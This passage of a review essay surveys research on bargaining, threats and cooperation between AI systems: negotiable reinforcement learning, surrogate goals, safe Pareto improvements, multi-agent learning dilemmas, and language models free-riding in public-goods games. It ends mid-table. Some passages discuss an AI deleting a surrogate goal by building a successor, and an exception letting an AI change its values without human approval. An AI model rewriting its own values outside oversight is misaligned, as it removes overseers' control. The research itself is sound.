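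The largest gap in the proposal is that it takes the fair division as given. Yudkowsky called his definition of fairness "magical" because utilities have no natural common scale. Doubling all of one agent's utilities doesn't affect its choices, but it changes which division looks equal. He also acknowledged that nobody had derived the rule from a theory of rational choice. If a responder committed to rejecting anything below 9, he said, the proposer should offer 9 at most 55 percent of the time, so that the responder averages less than 5. This again assumes that both know what is fair.

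*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalised the 2013 idea to any number of players, each with a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk linked to Yudkowsky's post in a research agenda on changing how agents bargain without leaving any of them worse off. Economists have also continued to work on efficient bargaining procedures. In *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026), two players take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose. If both reason ahead correctly, they reach an efficient compromise. But the solution depends on putting their preferences on a common scale, and someone has to enforce the procedure.

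### One machine with two owners

Two parties could build one AI system together instead of building rival systems and bargaining through them. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worried that if two nations couldn't agree on what a shared AI should do, they would build separate ones and race, leaving each less time to make its system safe. MIRI announced his work in *New paper* (2017) as a result in "the theory of conflict resolution".

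The standard starting point is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Let U₁ and U₂ measure how much two owners, Alice and Bob, value each outcome. If they have the same beliefs about the world, then a machine that is Pareto-optimal for them must maximise the expected value of

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

for some fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Alice and Bob can then settle their conflict by bargaining over two numbers, which stay the same whatever happens later.

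Critch showed that fixed weights can fail when the owners have different beliefs. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will see a green one. Neither cares about the colour. An even split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. Critch proved that no machine with fixed weights can give both 27.

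His theorem says how the weights have to change. After the machine has made observations o, it must choose the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂].

Here P₁(o) is the probability Alice originally assigned to those observations, and E₁[U₁] is the value she would expect from the action after updating her beliefs on the observations. P₂(o) and E₂[U₂] are the same quantities for Bob.

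Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5, and the cake looks red. Alice had given this event a probability of 0.9 and Bob had given it 0.1. Her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 0.1 × 30 = 3, so Alice gets the cake. If they then saw a second event to which they had given the same probabilities, the ratio would be 81 to 1.

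The proof replaces the two owners with one imaginary owner. This owner thinks that with probability w₁ the world works as Alice believes and only her goals count, and that with probability w₂ the world works as Bob believes and only his goals count. The best machine for the imaginary owner is also Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob. It uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities as evidence comes in, so evidence that Alice was right about the world also increases the weight on her goals. Critch compared such a machine to a device for settling bets, because Alice and Bob each agree to it expecting to win.

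### Would the loser keep the bargain?

When the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing, though an even split would have given him 20. He agreed to the plan when he expected 27 from it, but now he has reason to want new terms. Critch and Russell (2017) suggested in *Servant of Many Masters* that explicit bets might make negotiations more successful, provided the owners were still willing to uphold the contract after the bets were settled.

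Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, studied this temptation in a simple grid game. One owner believed that the robot's moves always succeed and wanted it to reach goal 1. The other believed that each move fails with probability 0.2 and wanted it to reach goal 2. In a world where moves never failed, the robot first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first owner's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so after eight moves it was about six times its starting value, and the robot turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero at once.

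Desai and colleagues then ran 100 simulations from each point along the way to estimate how the losing owner would rate its prospects. The owner who wanted goal 2 remained optimistic until the robot turned, when its expected reward fell sharply. The owner whose weight fell to zero could see immediately that the robot would never reach goal 1. These owners had no way to leave the agreement, so the experiment measures the temptation to quit but doesn't test whether anyone would. Still, an owner with no weight left has nothing more to gain from the machine, and a state in that position might try to seize it or build its own. A machine strong enough to stop such a state might itself be a singleton.

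Critch did not recommend running the formula as it stands. In an interview with Filan (2020), he said that it trades fairness for cooperation, since people may agree to it only because they are wrong about what will happen, and then lose more influence with every observation. He wanted owners to share information before they agree. The 2017 paper had already suggested that Bob might give Alice information in return for more weight. It also noted that the theorem does not determine which starting weights the owners should choose or whether both would do better than on their own, since a machine that serves Alice alone is also Pareto-optimal. Another gap it listed was that owners might lie about their beliefs or goals to get better terms.

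This matters more if disagreements about facts last. Tomasik hoped that very rational agents would mostly resolve them, because each would treat the other's opinion as evidence. He relied partly on a theorem by Robert Aumann, which shows that people who start with the same beliefs cannot disagree if each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Critch told Filan that these assumptions are far from true of real people, who differ in genes, culture and education and often misunderstand what they disagree about. If he is right, bets of this kind will be available in most negotiations over a shared AI. By December 2020, however, only scattered individuals had shown interest in his framework, and he knew of no whole lab that had taken it up.

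## Threats between AI systems and surrogate goals

In the bargaining problems above, parties that fail to agree lose the benefits of a deal. Failure can be much worse if one party has threatened to harm the other unless it gets its way. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), since renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk, worked on an idea for making threats harmless even when someone carries them out.

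### Why FRI studied conflict

FRI's main concern was s-risks, or suffering risks, which it defined in 2017 as events that would cause suffering "on an astronomical scale", vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Research*). Sotala and Gloor (2017) argued in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that superintelligent AI could cause or prevent such events, and that these risks were comparable to human extinction in severity and probability.

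A year earlier, in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) had argued that avoiding the worst outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right. He proposed "fail-safe" measures to reduce the suffering an AI causes if its designers lose control of it. One was a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that would take over if the main goal failed certain safety checks. Another was an easily programmed dummy goal for early experiments that would lead to a tolerable outcome if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* developed this approach further.

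Most of Gloor's scenarios involve one dominant AI. Only one describes conflict between AI systems, which meet and fight while colonising space. In his other scenarios with an uncontrolled AI, suffering is a by-product. For example, the AI might run simulations that contain sentient minds or use worker programs that can suffer.

A threatener, by contrast, looks for whatever the target most wants to avoid. If the target is an AI that has learned what people care about, the most effective threat may be to kill people or do something worse to them. Carrying out such a threat could therefore lead directly to the outcomes FRI most wanted to prevent.

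Research on conflict was still a small part of FRI's output. The Center's research page lists about 30 items from 2017 and 2018, four of them labeled as work on multi-agent systems. Two are posts about surrogate goals, one is Oesterheld's paper on programs that simulate each other, and one is about AIs that race to improve themselves. The posts on surrogate goals meet the earlier conditions for mitigation work, whereas Gloor's report is mostly about a world with one dominant AI.

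### Alice and the platinum sphere

Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at FRI in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term and published the idea in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Her utility function, which measures how much she values each outcome, is U. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. To protect herself, Alice adds a goal she has no other reason to care about, which is to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Her new utility function is

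U′ = U + V,

where V represents her dislike of the sphere. If V has enough weight, Bob should threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses to pay and he carries out his threat, the result is a lump of platinum.

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) uses a simple game to show what Alice gains from changing her goals. Suppose Bob demands 20, and the outcome he threatens is worth −100 to Alice. Carrying out a threat usually leaves Bob worse off, but he might do it to protect his reputation, and Alice thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he would. Her expected loss from refusing is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is less than 20, so she refuses. If the sphere is also worth −100 under U′, she makes the same decision after changing her goals.

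| | Bob threatens to kill Alice, measured by U | Bob threatens to make the sphere, measured by U′ | Bob threatens to make the sphere, measured by U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Alice refuses and Bob carries out the threat | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Alice refuses and Bob backs down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average if Alice refuses | −10 | −10 | 0 |

Alice decides whether to adopt the surrogate goal while she still has her original goals, so she judges it by the last column. The surrogate goal saves her 10 on average if she refuses to pay, but nothing if she pays. If she thought Bob had a 30 percent chance of carrying out his threat, she would lose 30 on average by refusing, so she would hand over the 20 with or without the surrogate goal. Baumann acknowledged that surrogate goals do not stop extortionists from gaining resources, and suggested combining them with other defences.

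Few people could change their own values in this way, but a developer could build a surrogate goal into an AI system from the start.

### What a surrogate goal needs

Baumann's post is mostly about the conditions under which threats would move to the new goal. One condition is that the surrogate goal should not interfere with Alice's other goals. She chose the sphere because such spheres almost never occur naturally, so she can ignore them unless someone makes a threat. She could also design the goal to stay dormant until someone threatens her, but then she would need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary offers of trade, which Baumann considered quite difficult.

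The new goal should also be orthogonal to the old one, meaning that Bob cannot harm both with a single act. "Prevent murder" would be a poor choice, because a death threat would target both that goal and Alice's survival. Even if the goals are orthogonal, Bob might threaten both to put more pressure on Alice. Baumann suggested making her dislike grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob could increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger one instead.

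Making the surrogate goal credible is harder, because Bob bases his threat on what he believes Alice cares about. If he thinks the surrogate goal is a trick, he will threaten her life as before. Alice is then no worse off than if she had never changed, since she still cares about her life. But once she has changed, she has a reason to keep the new goal secret, because people who know about it can use it against her. She should therefore announce the change before making it. AI systems might make such a change credible by letting others inspect or simulate them.

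The change should also be threatener-neutral, making threats against Alice neither more nor less attractive. If making the platinum sphere is easier than carrying out a death threat, perhaps because murder is illegal, more people will try to extort her. If it is harder, potential threateners lose out and might punish her for adopting the goal. They would target her original goals, because only those can deter her before she makes the change. A surrogate goal that is neutral now may not stay neutral, since better mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap. Baumann suggested a rule that picks a different surrogate goal for each situation, so that the surrogate is always about as easy to threaten as the original goal.

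With many agents, surrogate goals also have to be coordinated. Alice's relatives don't want her to die either. If each of them adopts an unrelated surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere puts pressure only on her, while a threat to her life puts pressure on the whole family. Bob may then prefer to threaten her life. Baumann proposed a shared mapping from original goals to surrogate goals that preserves how similar or different the goals are. He didn't know how agents could agree on such a mapping, or how to stop them from choosing less common surrogate goals to attract fewer threats.

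Baumann also described a bolder version in which the surrogate goal is to prevent something that Alice originally considered excellent. If Bob carried out his threat, he would then be doing her a favour by her original standards. He thought this version "particularly brittle".

### Would the agent keep its surrogate goal?

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). He worried that an AI with a full description of human values also contains a description of what humans would hate most. An extortionist could use that description, and a design error that flipped a plus sign to a minus could make the AI pursue the worst outcomes. One apparent fix is to make the outcome the AI ranks lowest something harmless, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it.

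He argued that this fix would fail because the AI would want to remove it. The paper is a danger only because the AI cares about it, so an AI that wants to prevent the paper from existing can make it less likely to exist by building a successor that doesn't care. Alice has the same problem, because once she hates platinum spheres, she has a reason to delete that goal or to protect it with another surrogate.

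Baumann replied that she could commit to keeping her new values, for instance by caring about keeping them for their own sake. He admitted it was unclear how to implement such a commitment, since she might later discover a good reason to change. He also thought the problem would disappear for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which choose the best overall policy in advance and stick to it. If the best policy for U is to treat threats against the sphere as seriously as threats against its life, the agent does so without changing its goals.

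Yudkowsky's own fix was to choose an event that would happen at least once, even without a threat, unless the AI prevented it. The AI would then have a reason to keep caring about the event, because a successor that didn't care would let it happen. This conflicts slightly with Baumann's non-interference condition, since the AI has to spend some effort on prevention. Yudkowsky preferred to avoid the problem altogether by never giving an early AI a full description of human values.

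### The price of deflecting threats

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) added two difficulties. People often judge what others care about by what they do. Alice constantly avoids death but never does anything about platinum spheres, so her behaviour makes her original goal credible and her surrogate goal doubtful. She could spend resources on preventing spheres, but that would interfere with her other goals. Yudkowsky's fix might help because it gives the agent something visible to do.

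The other difficulty is that Bob has private information, so Alice doesn't know exactly how hard each threat would be for him. She may think the sphere is easier for him to threaten when he has reasons to prefer threatening her life. She can make him more likely to choose the sphere by picking a surrogate goal that is easier to threaten, but doing so strengthens his bargaining position.

Baumann's 2019 model quantifies this trade-off. Suppose Alice and Bob settle on a payment using Nash's bargaining rule, and both treat the threat as fully credible. If Alice would lose 100 and Bob would lose 10 when the threat is carried out, the rule gives Bob (100 − 10)/2 = 45. If he would lose only 4 by carrying out the surrogate threat, he gets (100 − 4)/2 = 48.

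In Baumann's main example, Bob's loss from each threat varies around an average with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results of his formulas if Bob carries out 10 percent of his threats and Alice would lose 100 from each one under her original goals.

| How much cheaper the surrogate threat is on average | Chance that Bob chooses it | Average harm avoided | Average extra payment to Bob |
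|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 9.2 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 9.8 | 1.50 |

The surrogate goal is clearly worth having here. If a carried-out threat harmed Alice by only 5, the harm avoided would be a twentieth as large, and the extra payments would exceed it in every row. The model therefore supports surrogate goals most strongly when the threatened harm is enormous, as in the cases FRI cared about most.

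### Safe Pareto improvements

By the end of 2018, nobody had published a proof that surrogate goals would work. An older version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's list has only two works from before 2019 devoted to the idea, both posts by Baumann. They contain an example, a set of conditions and several acknowledged obstacles, but no theorems. Oesterheld's 2018 proofs showed how programs can cooperate, but not how an agent can deflect a threat.

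The first rigorous treatment was *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). In the paper's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or hold back. If both commissions demand it and send troops, the countries fight a devastating war.

The two parliaments can instead agree to send no troops and to give their commissions false payoffs, which require each commission to treat conflicting demands, even with no troops behind them, as if they were as bad as war.

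| Decisions | With troops | Payoffs given to the commissions | Real payoffs without troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same decisions. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, nothing changes. Each parliament's instructions must take effect only if the other parliament gives matching ones, because a country without troops loses 5 to a country that has them.

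Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as before. It is "safe" because nobody has to predict what the commissions will do. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the chance of war is 1 in 16 and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The gain is larger if war is more likely. The proof assumes that the representatives never choose a move that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs.

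The agreement between the two countries resembles a surrogate goal that both sides adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer also found SPIs that need only one player to change its instructions, which is closer to Alice's situation. In their example, two robots share a resource. Robot 1 always gains by stealing from it, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both down. Robot 1's owner can commit it to choosing its projects as if it were stealing, without actually stealing. Robot 2 can then relax its guard, and both owners benefit.

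Deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete under certain assumptions, so the problem may be intractable for large games. It is much easier if the players can create new moves and assign them any payoffs the original game allows.

### Would safer conflict make agents more aggressive?

The last column of the table shows that, measured by the real payoffs, each country now always does better by demanding the desert. Demanding it yields 1 rather than 0 against a rival that also demands it, and 2 rather than 1 against a rival that holds back. A parliament that expects an SPI therefore has a reason to appoint a more aggressive commission. If only Aliceland does so, Bobbesia may get 0 instead of 1. If Aliceland's aggressive commission later meets a rival that has not agreed to an SPI, a real war could follow.

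The main objection in a 2021 critique by Vojta Kovařík, an AI researcher, is that safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) work as intended only if the players otherwise behave as if SPIs did not exist. This can fail even if nobody plans to exploit SPIs, because once conflict does less harm, aggressive representatives may do better and gradually replace cautious ones. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

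Oesterheld agreed that people who planned to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years would cause trouble if they made many decisions differently in the meantime. But he thought the condition was realistic in some cases, such as when an agent adopts a surrogate goal immediately and makes all its later decisions with that goal. The two countries could also pay their commissions according to the false payoffs, so that even a commission that knows an unarmed clash is harmless would lose money by causing one. This gives existing commissions the right incentives, though it doesn't stop a parliament from choosing aggressive commissioners.

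DiGiovanni's agenda describes two ways to make the condition more precise. "Participation independence" requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to make the same demands as if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60 percent whether or not the other side takes part satisfies the first condition, but it violates the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known that the other side would refuse. Researchers have not settled which condition a rival should insist on.

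The original argument also has a gap, which Oesterheld himself pointed out. The 2021 proof compares an SPI only with one default, in which representatives play the original game, so it doesn't show that a player should prefer the SPI to some third set of instructions.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) addressed this gap with programs that renegotiate. Suppose two AIs are bargaining over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Programs that renegotiate make the same demands, but if these conflict, both propose to fight without the device. Each does this only if the other is also willing to renegotiate.

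DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player always prefers to use a renegotiating program. They also found that, without agreeing on a particular improvement, players can secure at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. Nobody therefore does worse than by giving in completely, but renegotiation guarantees nothing better. The result assumes that players commit simultaneously, can check how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents, and do not expect harsher demands from rivals that refuse to take part.

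Another line of work reduces what players must be able to promise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied commitments that others can check afterwards. In one of their methods, a "token game", players first promise what they will really do after each combination of token moves, then choose those moves, which have no effect in themselves.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, November 2026) added payments to these games. In one version, the players sell a contract to an outside investor. Suppose two drivers would each lose 9 in a crash, while every other outcome is worth 6 to them in total. They promise to avoid the crash but to pay the investor 24 whenever their token moves would have caused one. If the investor expects this to happen 1 time in 36, the contract is worth 24/36, or two thirds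 of a unit. The drivers split that money whatever happens, and their incentives stay the same. Safe Pareto improvements of this kind exist in almost every game in which the players' interests are not completely opposed, provided an investor is willing to buy the contract.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested the versions without investors on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Token games with payments produced SPIs much more often than earlier methods did, and the gains were larger. But they tended to make it harder to agree on which SPI to use, since players can haggle over the payments. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already identified this "SPI selection problem", which brings back some of the bargaining that SPIs were meant to avoid.

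The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on SPIs in February 2026 and published DiGiovanni's agenda in April. According to the center's *Summer Update 2026*, its researchers have begun testing whether AI models make commitments that would rule out SPIs later, and are building a benchmark of how well models reason about SPIs. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at this reasoning, even when given substantial background material. The center estimates that only about 2.5 full-time posts are devoted to the problem.

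DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers could rule them out by mistake. A developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans.

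## Learning agents in social dilemmas

The agents in the last three sections mostly follow strategies that people worked out in advance. Modern AI systems get much of their behaviour from training, so it also matters whether training leads them to cooperate. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook studied this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually learns to favour those that earn more reward. They placed their agents in social dilemmas, which are games like the prisoner's dilemma but often with more players or more complicated moves.

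Computer scientists had already spent years studying how software agents with different owners might get along. *Rules of Encounter* (1994), by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, looked for rules under which self-interested programs would gain nothing by strategic manipulation. In one example, a telephone collects bids from several long-distance carriers and picks the cheapest. If the winner receives what it bid, a carrier that could afford to charge 18 cents a minute might ask for 21 and lose the call to a rival asking for 20. If the winner receives the second-lowest bid instead, each carrier does best by bidding its true price. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposed laws for programmers to adopt beforehand, such as a rule that every robot keeps to the right of a path, which prevents head-on collisions without negotiation. It assumed that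 everyone would obey. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that if each agent has a different designer, some laws might be irrational to follow.

### Apples and wolves

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents on two simple video games. In one, Gathering, the players collect apples worth 1 point each. They can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice disappears for a while. Hits earn no points, but the shooter has the apples to itself while the other player is gone.

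Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player was removed after being hit. They trained the agents for 40 million steps and measured how often they fired. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful. If apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, agents had nothing to gain from fighting.

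In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. A wolf can catch it alone, but both earn more if they are close together when it is caught. Raising the bonus for a joint capture or widening the distance that counted as close led to more joint captures. Some wolves met before hunting, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner.

Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attributed this to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. In these games, at least, extra capacity helped agents learn the harder behaviour, whether or not it was cooperative.

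Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, the extra apples from attacking a rival come later, so patient agents have more reason to attack. The finding is surprising because patience usually supports cooperation in repeated games by making players care about later retaliation.

### Learning that anticipates the opponent's learning

Leibo's agents treated each other as part of the environment, so they ignored how their own behaviour would affect what the other learned. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that takes this effect into account.

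Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine how two agents behave. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent has five: its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. V₁ and V₂ are the total rewards the agents can expect, with later rewards counting for less. An ordinary learner changes its behaviour in whatever direction raises its own reward fastest, treating the opponent as fixed:

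θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁V₁ is the gradient, which shows how V₁ responds to small changes in θ₁, and δ sets the size of the step. A LOLA agent expects its opponent to take a learning step of its own, η∇₂V₂, and tries to maximise its reward after that step. This adds a term to the rule:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how the agent's reward depends on the opponent's behaviour, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's behaviour changes what the opponent learns to do.

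A simplified case shows why the extra term favours reciprocity. Suppose the agent cooperates 75 percent of the time after its opponent cooperates and 25 percent of the time after its opponent defects, a gap of r = 0.5. With the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table above, cooperating lowers the opponent's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2r = 1 in the next round, so the opponent breaks even. If the opponent cooperates half the time, widening the gap by cooperating more after cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 per unit of r, so an ordinary learner narrows the gap. But each unit of r also adds 2 to the opponent's incentive to cooperate, and each unit of extra cooperation by the opponent raises the agent's payoff by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The LOLA term is therefore 2 × 1.5 × η = 3η. If η is above one sixth, this exceeds the 0.5 loss, and the agent becomes more reciprocal.

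Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times under each rule. They subtracted 3 from every payoff in the table, so two agents that always cooperate each earn −1 per round, and two that always defect each earn −2. "Exact" agents calculated their gradients precisely, while the others estimated them from sample games.

| Both agents use | Rate of tit-for-tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
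| Ordinary learning, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Ordinary learning, estimated | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, estimated | 66.4% | −1.17 |

Selfish developers would have a reason to adopt LOLA in this game. In a separate test, switching from ordinary learning to LOLA raised an agent's reward from −1.99 to −1.28 against an ordinary learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent. A more elaborate version, which assumed its opponent used LOLA, did worse against a LOLA agent than LOLA itself did.

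LOLA was less reliable when agents had less information. In the Coin Game, a player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. When LOLA agents could read the opponent's parameters, about 80 percent of the coins they picked up were their own colour. When they had to infer the parameters from behaviour, this fell to about 60 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from picking up coins indiscriminately.

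LOLA also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (Willi et al., 2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. *LOQA* (2024) lists several successors that try to correct this and other faults.

### Tit-for-tat from trained policies

LOLA needs an opponent that learns over many games. At Facebook, Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted an agent that could sustain cooperation with a stranger it met only once (*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, 2017). Tit-for-tat does not carry over directly to video games, because no single action in them amounts to cooperating.

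Their agent first trains against copies of itself, learning to cooperate by maximising the two players' combined reward and to defect by maximising only its own. In a real game it starts by cooperating. Whenever its partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game with and without that departure to estimate how much the partner gained. Once these gains add up to more than a set threshold, the agent defects for just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then cooperates again.

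Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this agent on a version of the Coin Game, with 1,000 games for each pairing. The table shows the average score of the strategy on the left against each partner.

| | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| **Always defects** | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| **Plays tit-for-tat** | 69 | −14 | 63 |

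Cheating an unconditional cooperator raises a player's score from 68 to 109, while cheating the tit-for-tat agent lowers it from 65 to 32. A new selfish agent trained against the tit-for-tat agent learned to cooperate. The method also worked in a version of the Atari game Pong in which a player gains 1 for scoring and loses 2 when the opponent scores, so the best joint result is an endless rally.

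A harsher agent, which defected forever after any move that differed from its own cooperative policy, scored only 2 against a copy of itself in the Coin Game. It treated harmless differences as cheating, much as Tennenholtz's program defects against an opponent whose code differs by one comment. Judging a partner by the effects of its moves avoids this mistake, but it requires a good simulator of the game and agreement on what counts as cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that any two cooperative policies would work together and divide the rewards the same way, which leaves out the bargaining problem.

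### Guilt and envy

A designer could instead change what agents want. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for people. If agent i earns rᵢ in a group of N, its utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(N − 1)) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

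where the sums run over all the other agents. The α term acts like envy and the β term like guilt. The strongest results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, if one of five agents has 10 apples and the rest have 6, guilt costs the leader 0.2 and envy costs each of the others 5. Because the games unfold over time, the agents compared running totals of recent rewards.

In the Cleanup game, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Groups of five guilty agents reached a stable arrangement in which two did most of the cleaning and the whole group earned much more. Envy had no such benefit. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. Guilt helped only slightly in this game, but a single envious agent could protect the orchard by fining those who took too much. Each fine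 took 1 point from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target, so the group lost a large share of its gains to punishment.

Hughes and colleagues found that guilty agents were easy to exploit, and that the method worked only if most of the group felt guilt. This is a serious weakness when AI systems have different owners, because a developer who left guilt out would benefit from everyone else's restraint. LOLA and tit-for-tat are more promising in this respect, because each can benefit the agent that uses it.

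### Why the researchers did this work

Only the LOLA paper links its subject to serious danger. Foerster and colleagues expected learning agents to take an active part in society, and warned that failing to give them reciprocity "would lead to disastrous outcomes". But the future application they named was self-driving cars, and they did not discuss systems powerful enough to threaten human control.

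The other motives were less related to AI safety. Leibo and colleagues wanted to describe the social effects of a given learning rule, as a model of real social dilemmas. Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted useful agents for everyday situations that mix selfish and shared interests. Hughes and colleagues hoped to learn what makes people cooperate, and to build agents that handle group tasks as people do. The 1990s research dealt with telephone networks, scheduling assistants and mobile robots.

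LOLA counts as mitigation work under the three conditions set out earlier if "powerful AI systems" is read broadly. The Facebook and DeepMind papers are borderline, like the game theory of software agents, and the budget counts given later exclude all of this work. The two communities were in closer contact by 2020, when *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* drew on comments from DeepMind's multi-agent team as well as from Bostrom and Critch.

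### Language models in the same dilemmas

Researchers now study these questions with language models, which can play a new game from a written description without special training. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60 percent before the members shared it equally. With all seven in one pool, an agent got back only about 0.23 of each token it contributed. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward and punish one another.

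Models without special training in step-by-step reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. With o1-mini, 69 percent of agents were free riders, meaning they contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

By 2026 the gap between the two kinds of model had largely closed, because both defected. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four one-shot dilemmas, telling each to maximise its own points. The newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. The researchers then added arrangements that should make cooperation rational. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows payoffs after simulated selection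 had made higher-earning models more common.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
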